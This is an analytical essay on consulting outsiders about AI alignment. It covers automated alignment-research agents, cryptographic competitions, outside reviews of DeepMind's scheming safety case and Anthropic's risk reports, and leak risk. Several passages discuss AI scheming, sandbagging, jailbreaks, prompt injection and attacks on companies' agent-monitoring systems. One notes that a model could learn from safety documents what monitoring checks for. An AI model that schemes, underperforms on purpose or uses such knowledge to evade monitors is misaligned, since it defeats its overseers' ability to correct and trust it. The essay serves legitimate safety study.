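The researchers chose ten alignment failures for which tests exist, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a small open model and checked its score. The agents shared their results and repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours. Each test measured how much of the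 gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method closed. A method's score was an average over three to five tests, calculated so that failing to improve on any one of them gave a score of zero. The researchers excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

The human ideas came from 28 researchers with at least a year of technical work in AI safety, and 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They came from the data company Surge AI's vetted pool, earned $150 an hour and had up to eight hours per idea. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up a proposal, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each submission. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested those ideas.

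The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea scored above zero while leaving the model's abilities intact. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the hardware, while a single human idea could cost $1,200.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted a method without seeing it run, whereas the agents learned from each attempt. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues add that the 28 may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and that staff at frontier companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas. Anthropic sells the model that won, but it has published the code so that others can repeat the work.

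For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while proposals from six human researchers averaged 20 per cent. It also reports that the agents' best method performed 20 per cent better than the best human one. The best human idea must therefore have closed around 60 to 70 per cent of the gap, more than three times the human average. When proposals vary this much and a judge can assess them quickly and fairly accurately, asking six people is far better than asking one, as the search model predicts.

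Chen and colleagues also tested whether starting from human ideas helped. Thirty runs began from one human idea each and thirty began without one, and the two groups did about equally well. For jailbreaks, they gave five agents in a team five different human ideas. Those teams explored more widely at first but lost the extra variety within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the run, teams with and without human ideas all worked mostly within one family of methods.

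Outside researchers seem to have helped mainly through papers they had already published, which the project could use without showing them anything. All the agents began by reading published research, and they relied heavily on it. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals built on one known technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from agents that had no internet access, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. However, each figure comes from a single run, and repeat runs varied by more than this difference.

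Researchers outside Anthropic had also written many of the tests, including MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure, and HarmBench, which measures whether it complies with harmful requests. Good tests mattered a great deal. One team working on prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model processes) had only one test to guide it, and its winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test. On two tests the team had not seen, the method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and made the model nearly 12 per cent worse on the other. An outsider may therefore improve the design more by contributing a new kind of test than by contributing a training method.

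All this work concerns failures that somebody can already measure, in small models and short experiments. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and which humans systematically misjudge. Automated research on such tasks could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

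That seems to leave the fuzzy tasks to people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* acknowledges that human researchers also make undetected errors on these tasks, but it expects errors in automated research to be harder to spot, partly because training pushes AI systems towards whatever people approve of. Human outsiders therefore keep an advantage on the tasks where automation is least trustworthy. These are also the tasks on which a project will find it hardest to tell whether the outsiders' ideas are good.

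### Why cipher competitions found designs

Open calls in cryptography have produced designs, with the winners coming from outside the sponsoring agency. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for a successor to the Data Encryption Standard, whose 56-bit keys had become short enough for a machine to try them all. NIST accepted 15 candidates in 1998, narrowed them to five in 1999 and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) a year later and now protects much of the world's internet traffic.

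NIST opened another competition in 2016, for encryption and signature methods that a future quantum computer could not break. It admitted 69 candidates and announced the first four winners in July 2022. Two other candidates that had reached the late rounds were broken that year. In February, Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, which showed that he could recover a secret key for the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in about 53 hours.

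At the end of July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys. NIST had advanced SIKE to a further round less than four weeks earlier. Their attack on the smallest version of SIKE took about an hour on a single processor core and used a 1997 theorem from pure geometry. Like the crystallographer who solved the toxicology problem on InnoCentive, they succeeded by applying existing knowledge from another field.

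The process began with claims precise enough to refute. SIKE's designers said that its smallest version was about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which has roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. An hour of computing showed that the claim was false, and no panel had to interpret the result. Alignment has no comparable definition of success. ARC came closest by borrowing the cryptographers' method of proposing designs and trying to break them, but its counterexamples were hypothetical scenarios. Nobody could test whether a real model would fail in the ways they described, and ARC alone decided whether a proposal had survived.

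NIST then published the designs in full and let anyone attack them. Rivals had good reason to try, and so did academics, who could publish a successful attack. At the first AES conference in 1998, cryptographers broke Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, on the day it was presented. Others could check each attack. An alignment method can be just as public, and outsiders can attack it on open models, as they can with Chen and colleagues' code. But a frontier company's latest model is usually secret, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a much stronger one. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a cipher cannot do.

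These attacks never proved that the surviving designs were secure, and there is no such proof for AES either. People trust AES because capable cryptographers have looked for a practical way to break it for 25 years without finding one. So a field can make progress without a test for safety if it has a good enough test for failure and enough people applying it. This is encouraging for alignment, although this approach depends on failures being visible when they happen.

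The method also depends on failures being harmless. When cryptographers broke SIKE and Rainbow, little of value relied on either scheme, and the designers lost some years of work. People can study today's weaker AI models in much the same way, but they could not practice like this on the concealed failures that Kokotajlo fears in stronger systems.

Public competitions to find secure designs can take years. NIST took more than four years to get from its first announcement to the AES standard, and almost eight from its call for quantum-resistant methods to the first finished standards in August 2024. Even that was barely enough time for researchers to break SIKE, whose underlying idea dates from 2011 and had survived eleven years of public study. A two-year competition could have chosen a design that was later broken. The ELK contest lasted about six weeks, and Resolution's founders think that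 superintelligence may arrive within a few years.

NIST could do without SIKE because it had already chosen Kyber, a method for the same job that relies on different mathematics. Alignment researchers often have no such alternative. Irving gives the example of debate, a proposal in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Beth Barnes's team at OpenAI tested it with human debaters and, much as cryptographers do, found and fixed several flaws in quick succession. They then found one they could not fix, which let a dishonest debater win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could locate the mistake. Irving says there is still no good solution.

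Parts of the problem may still suit an open call. Resolution hopes to prove that, under stated assumptions about the training process, certain training methods reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerably low level given enough training time and data. Outsiders could look for flaws in such a theorem as precisely as cryptographers look for flaws in a cipher. However, the founders do not aim to prove it for actual neural networks, so a proven method could still fail when used to train one.

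## What outside reviewers have found in existing designs

Finding faults in an AI design is easier for outsiders than inventing a safe one, as with TopCoder's challenges and the attacks on ciphers. To show that a system is safe, a project has to deal with every way it could do serious harm, while a critic only has to find one that the project missed. The staff can often check that error without settling whether the whole design is safe. Premise 3, that the project can tell good contributions from bad ones, should therefore be easier to meet for outside review than for design input. It doesn't follow that the project will act on the good ones, which is premise 4.

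### How many critics it takes

If a safety argument has one serious flaw and each reviewer independently has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it, five reviewers have a 67 per cent chance of finding it between them, ten have 89 per cent and twenty have 99 per cent. Further reviewers add almost nothing. If only one reader in a thousand would notice the flaw, twenty reviewers have a 2 per cent chance of finding it, while ten thousand are almost certain to. Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers would therefore help mainly with such obscure flaws, and only if they did not all share the same blind spots.

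Some flaws need little interpretation because engineers can repeat the attack that got past a monitor. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier models, has twice sent staff to attack the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own AI agents. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee spent three weeks on some of Anthropic's systems in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities.

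Flaws in a written argument are less clear-cut. A critic who refutes a safety case shows that the project lacks good grounds for calling the system safe, but the system may be safe anyway, and the critic may not know how to improve it.

### DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that addressed scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances and of how people oversee it. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have the abilities it would need.

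Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They worked from published documents, though DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

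The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. Two of them then each took one branch of the argument, listed objections to every step and criticised the other's list. The team also independently worked out how such a model might cause harm, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case was inadequate.

Many of the gaps the reviewers found concerned what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm or said whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether the case had played a part in the decision to deploy the model or was only research.

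The reviewers also found gaps in the evidence. They thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. Its premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm rested on a short analogy with employees.

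The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 against that premise. A faulty software update, with no stealth involved, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The example bears on DeepMind's formal claim that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, since a misaligned model might deliberately cause a similar failure. DeepMind could reply that an accident is not scheming, and its paper is mostly about scheming. I find the reviewers' other main example weaker. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing bad code. That loss is below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers themselves set for severe harm.

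Between them, the team members had noticed many of the problems on first reading, and the more experienced members had noticed more. They write that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. This fits the arithmetic, in which a few competent readers find nearly all the flaws that are fairly easy to see.

The main text of the review does not report any change at DeepMind. Any change would have come too late for the model in question, because the review appeared eleven months after DeepMind's case, and DeepMind had claimed only that the case would hold for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers' suggested improvements, such as more realistic tests and a clear description of the system, would mostly improve the argument rather than the model, though the model might change if a better test exposed a fault in it.

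An overlapping team later tried to show how such criticism could influence the engineering. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. Starting from DeepMind's case, they played the company's staff and asked what a manager would have to understand before approving the plan. They report that this changed both the system and the argument for its safety. However, the same people acted as critics and builders, and they had no product to ship.

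### Reviews at a developer's invitation

OpenAI asked for outside criticism before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. OpenAI therefore trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and tested whether it reached the "High" level in the company's safety policy. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers.

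According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent and 2 of the other 10. It added training data, replaced or updated some tests and reported its results more fully. Its reasons for declining the rest were mostly practical. It kept one set of questions in which a reviewer had found errors, because few public alternatives existed and dropping it would have made models harder to compare. It also declined to run its new tests on older models because it expected to learn little from them.

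This is good but limited evidence for premise 4. The reviewers could say exactly what they wanted done, and most of the urgent requests needed only modest extra work. But the reviewers were improving a measurement. A better measurement could have stopped the release or led OpenAI to build the models differently, but OpenAI still concluded that the models were below its threshold and released them.

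In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR thought the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

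Anthropic responded by revising the report. METR expected the public version to change along lines it had already seen, as it had after its March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage. Yet in its updated review of the R&D section, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic can easily correct a miscounted answer, but it may need a new survey to get better evidence.

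By August the subject had become more urgent. Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold, which Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). The threshold is reached when AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. If it has already crossed the threshold, those protections should be in place now.

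Anthropic said in its August risk report that its research had not doubled in speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

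On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. With the review, it published a longer study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on 11 weeks of work with access to internal test scores and about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader judgement was that improvement was about twice as fast, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

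With a range that wide, nobody can say for certain whether the true figure is above or below two. The review was still useful, because a company that treats "just under two" as "perhaps" rather than "no" has a reason to start on the protections it promised instead of putting them off. Ajeya Cotra of METR, describing her colleagues' report, went further and said it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

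Anthropic did not dispute the findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its own policy, and new steps on safety and security. That is a quicker and more substantial response than DeepMind's reviewers got, though Anthropic had not yet delivered on these promises in early November.

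### Comments on plans

Reviewers can also look at a plan before anyone has built the system, when the plan is easiest to change. In late 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI responded to OpenAI's published approach to alignment, which was to use AI that is not yet fully aligned to help align its successors. They disagreed with the approach but thought it important that OpenAI had a plan, and they praised the company for making it public. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same, with the sensitive parts "fuzzed out". Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan.

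Rob Bensinger, who wrote up the challenge for MIRI, argued that writing a plan forces a project to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where it can notice which ones conflict and what has to change when new information arrives. Others can debate the plan, and laboratories might compete to have the most sensible one. He accepted that a project might have to blur details that would help others build more capable AI. MIRI also asked readers to write down their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan before it published its criticisms. Yudkowsky wanted to see whether others would raise the same points without MIRI's help, a test of how much an extra reviewer adds that takes little effort.

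Some readers objected that MIRI should have shown the companies a draft, because MIRI might be wrong about how much planning they had done. Bensinger replied that people would publish less criticism if they had to clear it with its targets first. Another reader doubted that internet forums could provide serious reviews of difficult work, because such reviews take individuals a lot of time. Reviewing one document took DeepMind's reviewers four person-months, which supports that doubt. Anthropic published its general views on safety in March 2023, and DeepMind published a long account of its technical approach in April 2025. I don't know of any evidence that the challenge prompted either publication.

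Soares had a more direct chance to influence a plan when Altman sent him a draft of "Planning for AGI and beyond", the strategy statement OpenAI published in February 2023. Soares commented on the draft almost line by line. The published text only partly reflects his main objections.

| Soares's comment on the draft | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| It understates what AGI could do | It adds that new knowledge would change "the limits of possibility" |
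| AGI should not simply amplify human will | AGI should be an amplifier "of humanity" |
| Releasing weaker systems first does not avoid having only one chance to get things right | Doing so will "minimize" such situations, where the draft had "avoid" |
| The promise to change plans if the risks grow is vague | The promise now refers to plans for continuous deployment |
| Work on capabilities is far ahead of work on alignment | It adds that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress |
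| OpenAI's approach to alignment works only if early systems are already very well aligned | The sentence that referred to this approach is gone |
| Sharing access to early AGI widely would be dangerous | No change |
| Gradual deployment will not smooth out sudden changes | No change |

OpenAI thanked several other people for reading drafts, so Soares may not have caused all of these edits. Even if he did, most of them changed only the wording. The added sentence about safety progress comes closest to a new commitment, but it includes no number or date. The deletion is more informative because OpenAI removed a reference to building an automated alignment researcher without giving up the approach, and announced a large effort to build one in July 2023.

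Soares thought that Altman had made room in the text for more points of view without engaging much with the arguments. He partly blamed his own comments, which had been polite and full of agreement. I suspect that blunter comments would not have made much difference. OpenAI could check a miscounted answer or a faulty test, but nobody could show Altman that gradual deployment would fail, so he could disagree with that prediction, soften a sentence and continue as planned.

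### When reviewers advise against building

Reviewers sometimes conclude that nobody should build what they reviewed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be living cells made from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would largely fail to recognise such a cell, and that it could spread widely. They recommended that nobody try to make mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary.

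The group included people who had been working towards mirror cells. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up that aim after studying the risks. The people trying to build a cell were experts in assembling its parts, but assessing much of the danger required knowledge of immunology and ecology, so the group brought in specialists in both. I think this is the best example here of outside knowledge changing what a project builds.

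Its conclusion was also harder to establish than an ordinary criticism. One counterexample can refute an argument that a particular design is safe, but showing that no version would be safe requires considering every safeguard a builder might add. The scientists considered ways to engineer the cells so that they could not survive outside a laboratory, but judged these safeguards inadequate, partly because another group could leave them out.

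In the search model, a project picks the best proposal it has received. A sensible project would also compare that proposal with building nothing, so reviewers improve its decision if they show that every available proposal is worse than building nothing. But advice not to build is not evidence for premise 1, that a safer design may exist, because the reviewers have not found a safe way to reach the original goal.

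The mirror-life scientists offered something closer to a design. They did not want to stop work on individual mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting medicines and cannot reproduce. Researchers could keep much of the benefit by making these molecules instead of mirror organisms. Reviewers of an AGI project could similarly advise, for example, building specialised systems instead of a general agent.

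An AI company would find advice to stop harder to accept than mirror-cell researchers did. Few laboratories were working on mirror cells, none had a product to sell, and the danger was probably at least ten years away. Frontier AI companies have competitors and investors, and if one stopped, the others might carry on. MIRI has argued for years that nobody should build superintelligence with present methods, but the companies have continued. The warning about mirror bacteria may have been more persuasive because it came partly from people who were giving up their own research. An AI project that wants to know whether it should stop might benefit from including some of its own senior engineers in the review, so that its staff cannot dismiss the answer as the opinion of longtime opponents.

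### Who chooses the reviewers

A company that chooses its own reviewers can choose lenient ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* at METR, Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, the public learns only about the reviews it allows. Reviewers who hope to be invited back may also be lenient without being asked.

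Money is less of a problem for METR. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It also seems willing to criticize those companies. In May it told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold the company said it had not reached.

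However, the public cannot properly check the November finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers when an important finding rested on redacted material.

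The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked from published documents, and DeepMind had no evident power to stop them. But relying on these documents meant that they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing information that DeepMind may already have had, and they could not find out what the safety case was for. By contrast, METR could show that Anthropic's public account was more confident than its private one because Anthropic had let it read both.

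Brundage and colleagues would keep the access but reduce the company's control. They propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They would also look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps elect the company's board, could choose reviewers instead of the managers. It can already request an outside review of the risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not used this power for the August report and urges it to do so next time.

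## What leaks, to whom, and what it costs

An outsider who sees more of a project's work can usually judge it better, but can also leak more of it. Premise 5 is that the benefit of consultation exceeds the harm from leakage.

The harm from a leak depends on who gets the information, what they can do with it, and how soon they would have had it anyway. If a rival would have worked out a training method in two months, a leak gains them two months, even if the project had guarded the method closely.

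### Weights, methods, dangers and arguments

Model weights are the worst thing to lose, because whoever has them has a finished system. A thief with enough hardware can run it immediately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The closest rival laboratories might save a few months, while a group that could never have trained such a model might gain years. But reviewers seldom need the weights, so protecting the weights is mostly a matter of computer security. Consultation adds to the risk mainly when a thief can reach them through a reviewer's account or laptop.

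Algorithmic secrets are harder to contain because readers can remember them. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) separates data hazards, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough to guide a well-prepared developer. Even showing that something is possible can help others repeat it. A leaked idea would mainly help rivals who have the chips and the engineers but lack the idea, and it would save them at most the time they would have needed to find it themselves. Nobody has a good estimate of that time for the methods that matter most. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky speaks of somebody else building AGI "3 months or 2 years later".

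Knowledge of a danger can help almost anyone. If a project discovers that a training method makes models hide their reasoning, telling other projects helps them, since they might otherwise make the same mistake. News of a gap in a model's safeguards also helps people who want to misuse the model, until the developer closes the gap. Bostrom points out that an adversary has to search for effective ways to do harm among countless possible ones. Drawing attention to an effective one shortens the search even if the facts are already public. Trying to suppress discussion can have the same effect, because it suggests that the idea is valuable.

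A rival can learn from the safety argument itself how the project keeps its system under control, and a responsible rival might copy those methods. The argument also shows an attacker what the monitoring checks for, and a later model might learn this too if the document ends up in its training data. The evidence attached to the argument determines how much it speeds up a competitor.

### From six readers to ten thousand

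Suppose each reader independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking, on purpose or through carelessness. The chance that at least one of *N* readers leaks is then 1 − 0.995ᴺ, which is about 3 per cent for six readers and 39 per cent for a hundred. With ten thousand readers, a leak is practically certain, and about fifty of them would leak on average. To keep the risk of any leak among ten thousand readers below 5 per cent, each reader's chance would have to be below one in 195,000.

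Some readers are more likely to leak than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of them have a 30 per cent chance of leaking and the rest have a 0.2 per cent chance, so the average is still about 0.5 per cent. If the project picks readers blindly, the overall risk is the same as before. If it can identify and exclude the risky 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of a hundred readers leaks falls from 39 per cent to 18 per cent. A project will also tend to invite the people it trusts most first, so the first six reviewers are probably safer than the average reviewer among ten thousand.

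Leaks are not independent either. A scandal at the company could give many readers a motive to leak at once, or a hacker could break into the website they all use. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of such an event, and each reader's chance of leaking is 4.1 per cent if it happens and 0.1 per cent if it doesn't. The average is again 0.5 per cent.

| Readers | Alike and independent | Riskiest 1 per cent excluded | Shared cause |
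|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 39% | 18% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 67% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Under these assumptions, screening helps a good deal with a hundred readers and not at all with ten thousand. If leaks share a cause, they bunch together, which lowers the chance of any leak but makes it likely that several people will leak when one does. At the extreme, if a break-in at the website is the only danger, the number of readers hardly matters and the project should spend its money on securing the site.

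The project's own staff can leak too, and OpenAI has dismissed researchers over alleged leaks. If a thousand employees know a secret and each has the same 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak is above 99 per cent, and a hundred outsiders add about a quarter of a percentage point. If only thirty employees know it, the risk is 14 per cent, and the same hundred outsiders raise it to 48 per cent. Outsiders therefore add the most risk to small, secretive projects, which Kokotajlo thinks have the greatest need for them.

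The table also applies separately to each kind of information. Ten thousand people who can question a model will certainly reveal what it can do, but not a training method they haven't been shown.

### Leaks from good motives

Screening for disloyalty will miss readers who leak because they think it is right. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. Each member wants to do good, estimates the step's value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to contain somebody who overestimates its value enough to act.

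The formula is the same as for leaks, but each person's chance now comes from honest misjudgement. If the step's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates, each person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, and the chance that at least one of four people does so is about 50 per cent. An individual chance of 0.5 per cent corresponds to a value about 2.6 standard deviations below zero. For a leak that harmful, 199 readers in 200 would see that it was a mistake, but at least one of ten thousand well-meaning readers would almost certainly still make it.

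One of their examples is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which only four governments are thought to have known until the late 1970s. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and printed it because they believed nuclear secrecy was keeping the public out of nuclear policy. They accepted that this might help other countries build the weapon. People without access to an algorithmic secret may likewise be able to reconstruct it.

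Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold back enough to correct for the bias. They could vote and respect the result, or each could demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In one version of the model, with four people, each would act alone only if the benefit seemed to be at least one standard deviation above zero. A project could apply the idea by giving its reviewers an independent body to take their worries to, so that they have an alternative to going to the press.

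Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their warning about acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most people with the same clearance would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the bias towards acting alone can be real even if pressures towards conformity have outweighed it. For an AI project, much depends on what the reviewer reveals. Ellsberg's case resembles that of a reviewer who reveals a danger the company is hiding, and it offers little support to one who gives away a training method.

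### The case for closure

Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* explains why a company's loss of its lead could matter to everyone. Some part of the control mechanism may be impossible to design or install until the rest of the system works. If this takes six months, a project with a nine-month lead can stop and do it, but a project with a three-month lead has to give up first place or skip the work. The same applies if safety makes a system slower. A developer far ahead of its rivals could accept an AI that runs at a hundredth of the speed for a while, but one in a close race probably could not.

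Sharing methods also brings more projects close to the frontier, which makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each project independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five projects and 88 per cent with twenty.

Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" provided it did not spill over too far into other things. He also argued that outsiders might help safety more than capability, because developers get frequent objective feedback on what their system can do but much less on whether it is safe. This makes it easier for them to fool themselves about safety, and outsiders may correct that. He noted that information released long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway. A project can therefore consult more freely early on, although the design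 that most needs checking may not exist until late.

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which Yudkowsky wrote in November 2017 and published in 2022, calls for much stricter secrecy. It lists six requirements for a project to have a real chance of building AGI safely, and two of them concern secrecy. The first is that everyone on the project agrees to keep its discoveries inside, and that people get only the information they need. The second is security good enough that a major government could not steal the code quietly without an unusual effort. That means background checks like those for government security clearance, and running the AGI on machines with no internet connection.

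His reasoning depends on a forecast that, for at least a year, the project will have an AGI but be unable to align it well enough to use it to stop others from destroying the world. During that period, anyone with the code could remove the AGI's restrictions, run it at full power and cause a catastrophe. He thought leaked ideas would be nearly as bad, guessing that they would let others build a dangerous AGI with a tenth of the labour. He also thought that a project's secrecy is only as good as its weakest part, so merging a tightly closed project with a looser one produces a loose project with a closed group inside it. By that standard, one unscreened reviewer with full access could undo everyone else's precautions.

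Another of Yudkowsky's requirements makes it harder to defend keeping a project closed. He wanted the technical leader to be able to invent new safety measures when the existing ones turn out to be wrong, and he thought people with only ordinary caution might not recognise such a person. A closed project without such a leader may therefore never notice that it lacks one. He named only himself and Paul Christiano as people attempting work of the necessary depth, and suggested looking for more among brilliant computer security researchers. He would bring the right people inside and put them in charge, which avoids most of the leak problem but works only if the project already knows whom to hire.

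In November 2018, Nate Soares's *2018 Update* announced that MIRI itself would not share the technical details of its new research any time soon. Its staff were looking for, among other things, a foundation for optimisation as broadly useful as gradient descent (the method used to train today's neural networks) but more transparent and easier to align. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

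MIRI feared that its insights might help others build more capable AI. It also thought that researchers would hold back their thinking if they had to worry about the consequences of each idea, and that privacy would let them think freely. MIRI was also in a hurry, and Soares wrote that he was no longer putting much time into papers.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment would at least produce data on what happens when an AI research organisation takes such a step. The first data came two years later, when MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported limited progress in the research its leaders had been most excited about. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* said it was scaling that work back and looking for new approaches. In January 2024, Malo Bourgon wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the alignment field as a whole was very unlikely to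 progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

This is only weak evidence against closed research. Soares had called the work "blue sky" research, which often fails whether or not anyone publishes it, and MIRI was a small organisation that had expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020. There was also no open version of the programme to compare it with. But secrecy did make the failure less useful to others, who could not see which approaches had failed or suggest a way round the obstacle.

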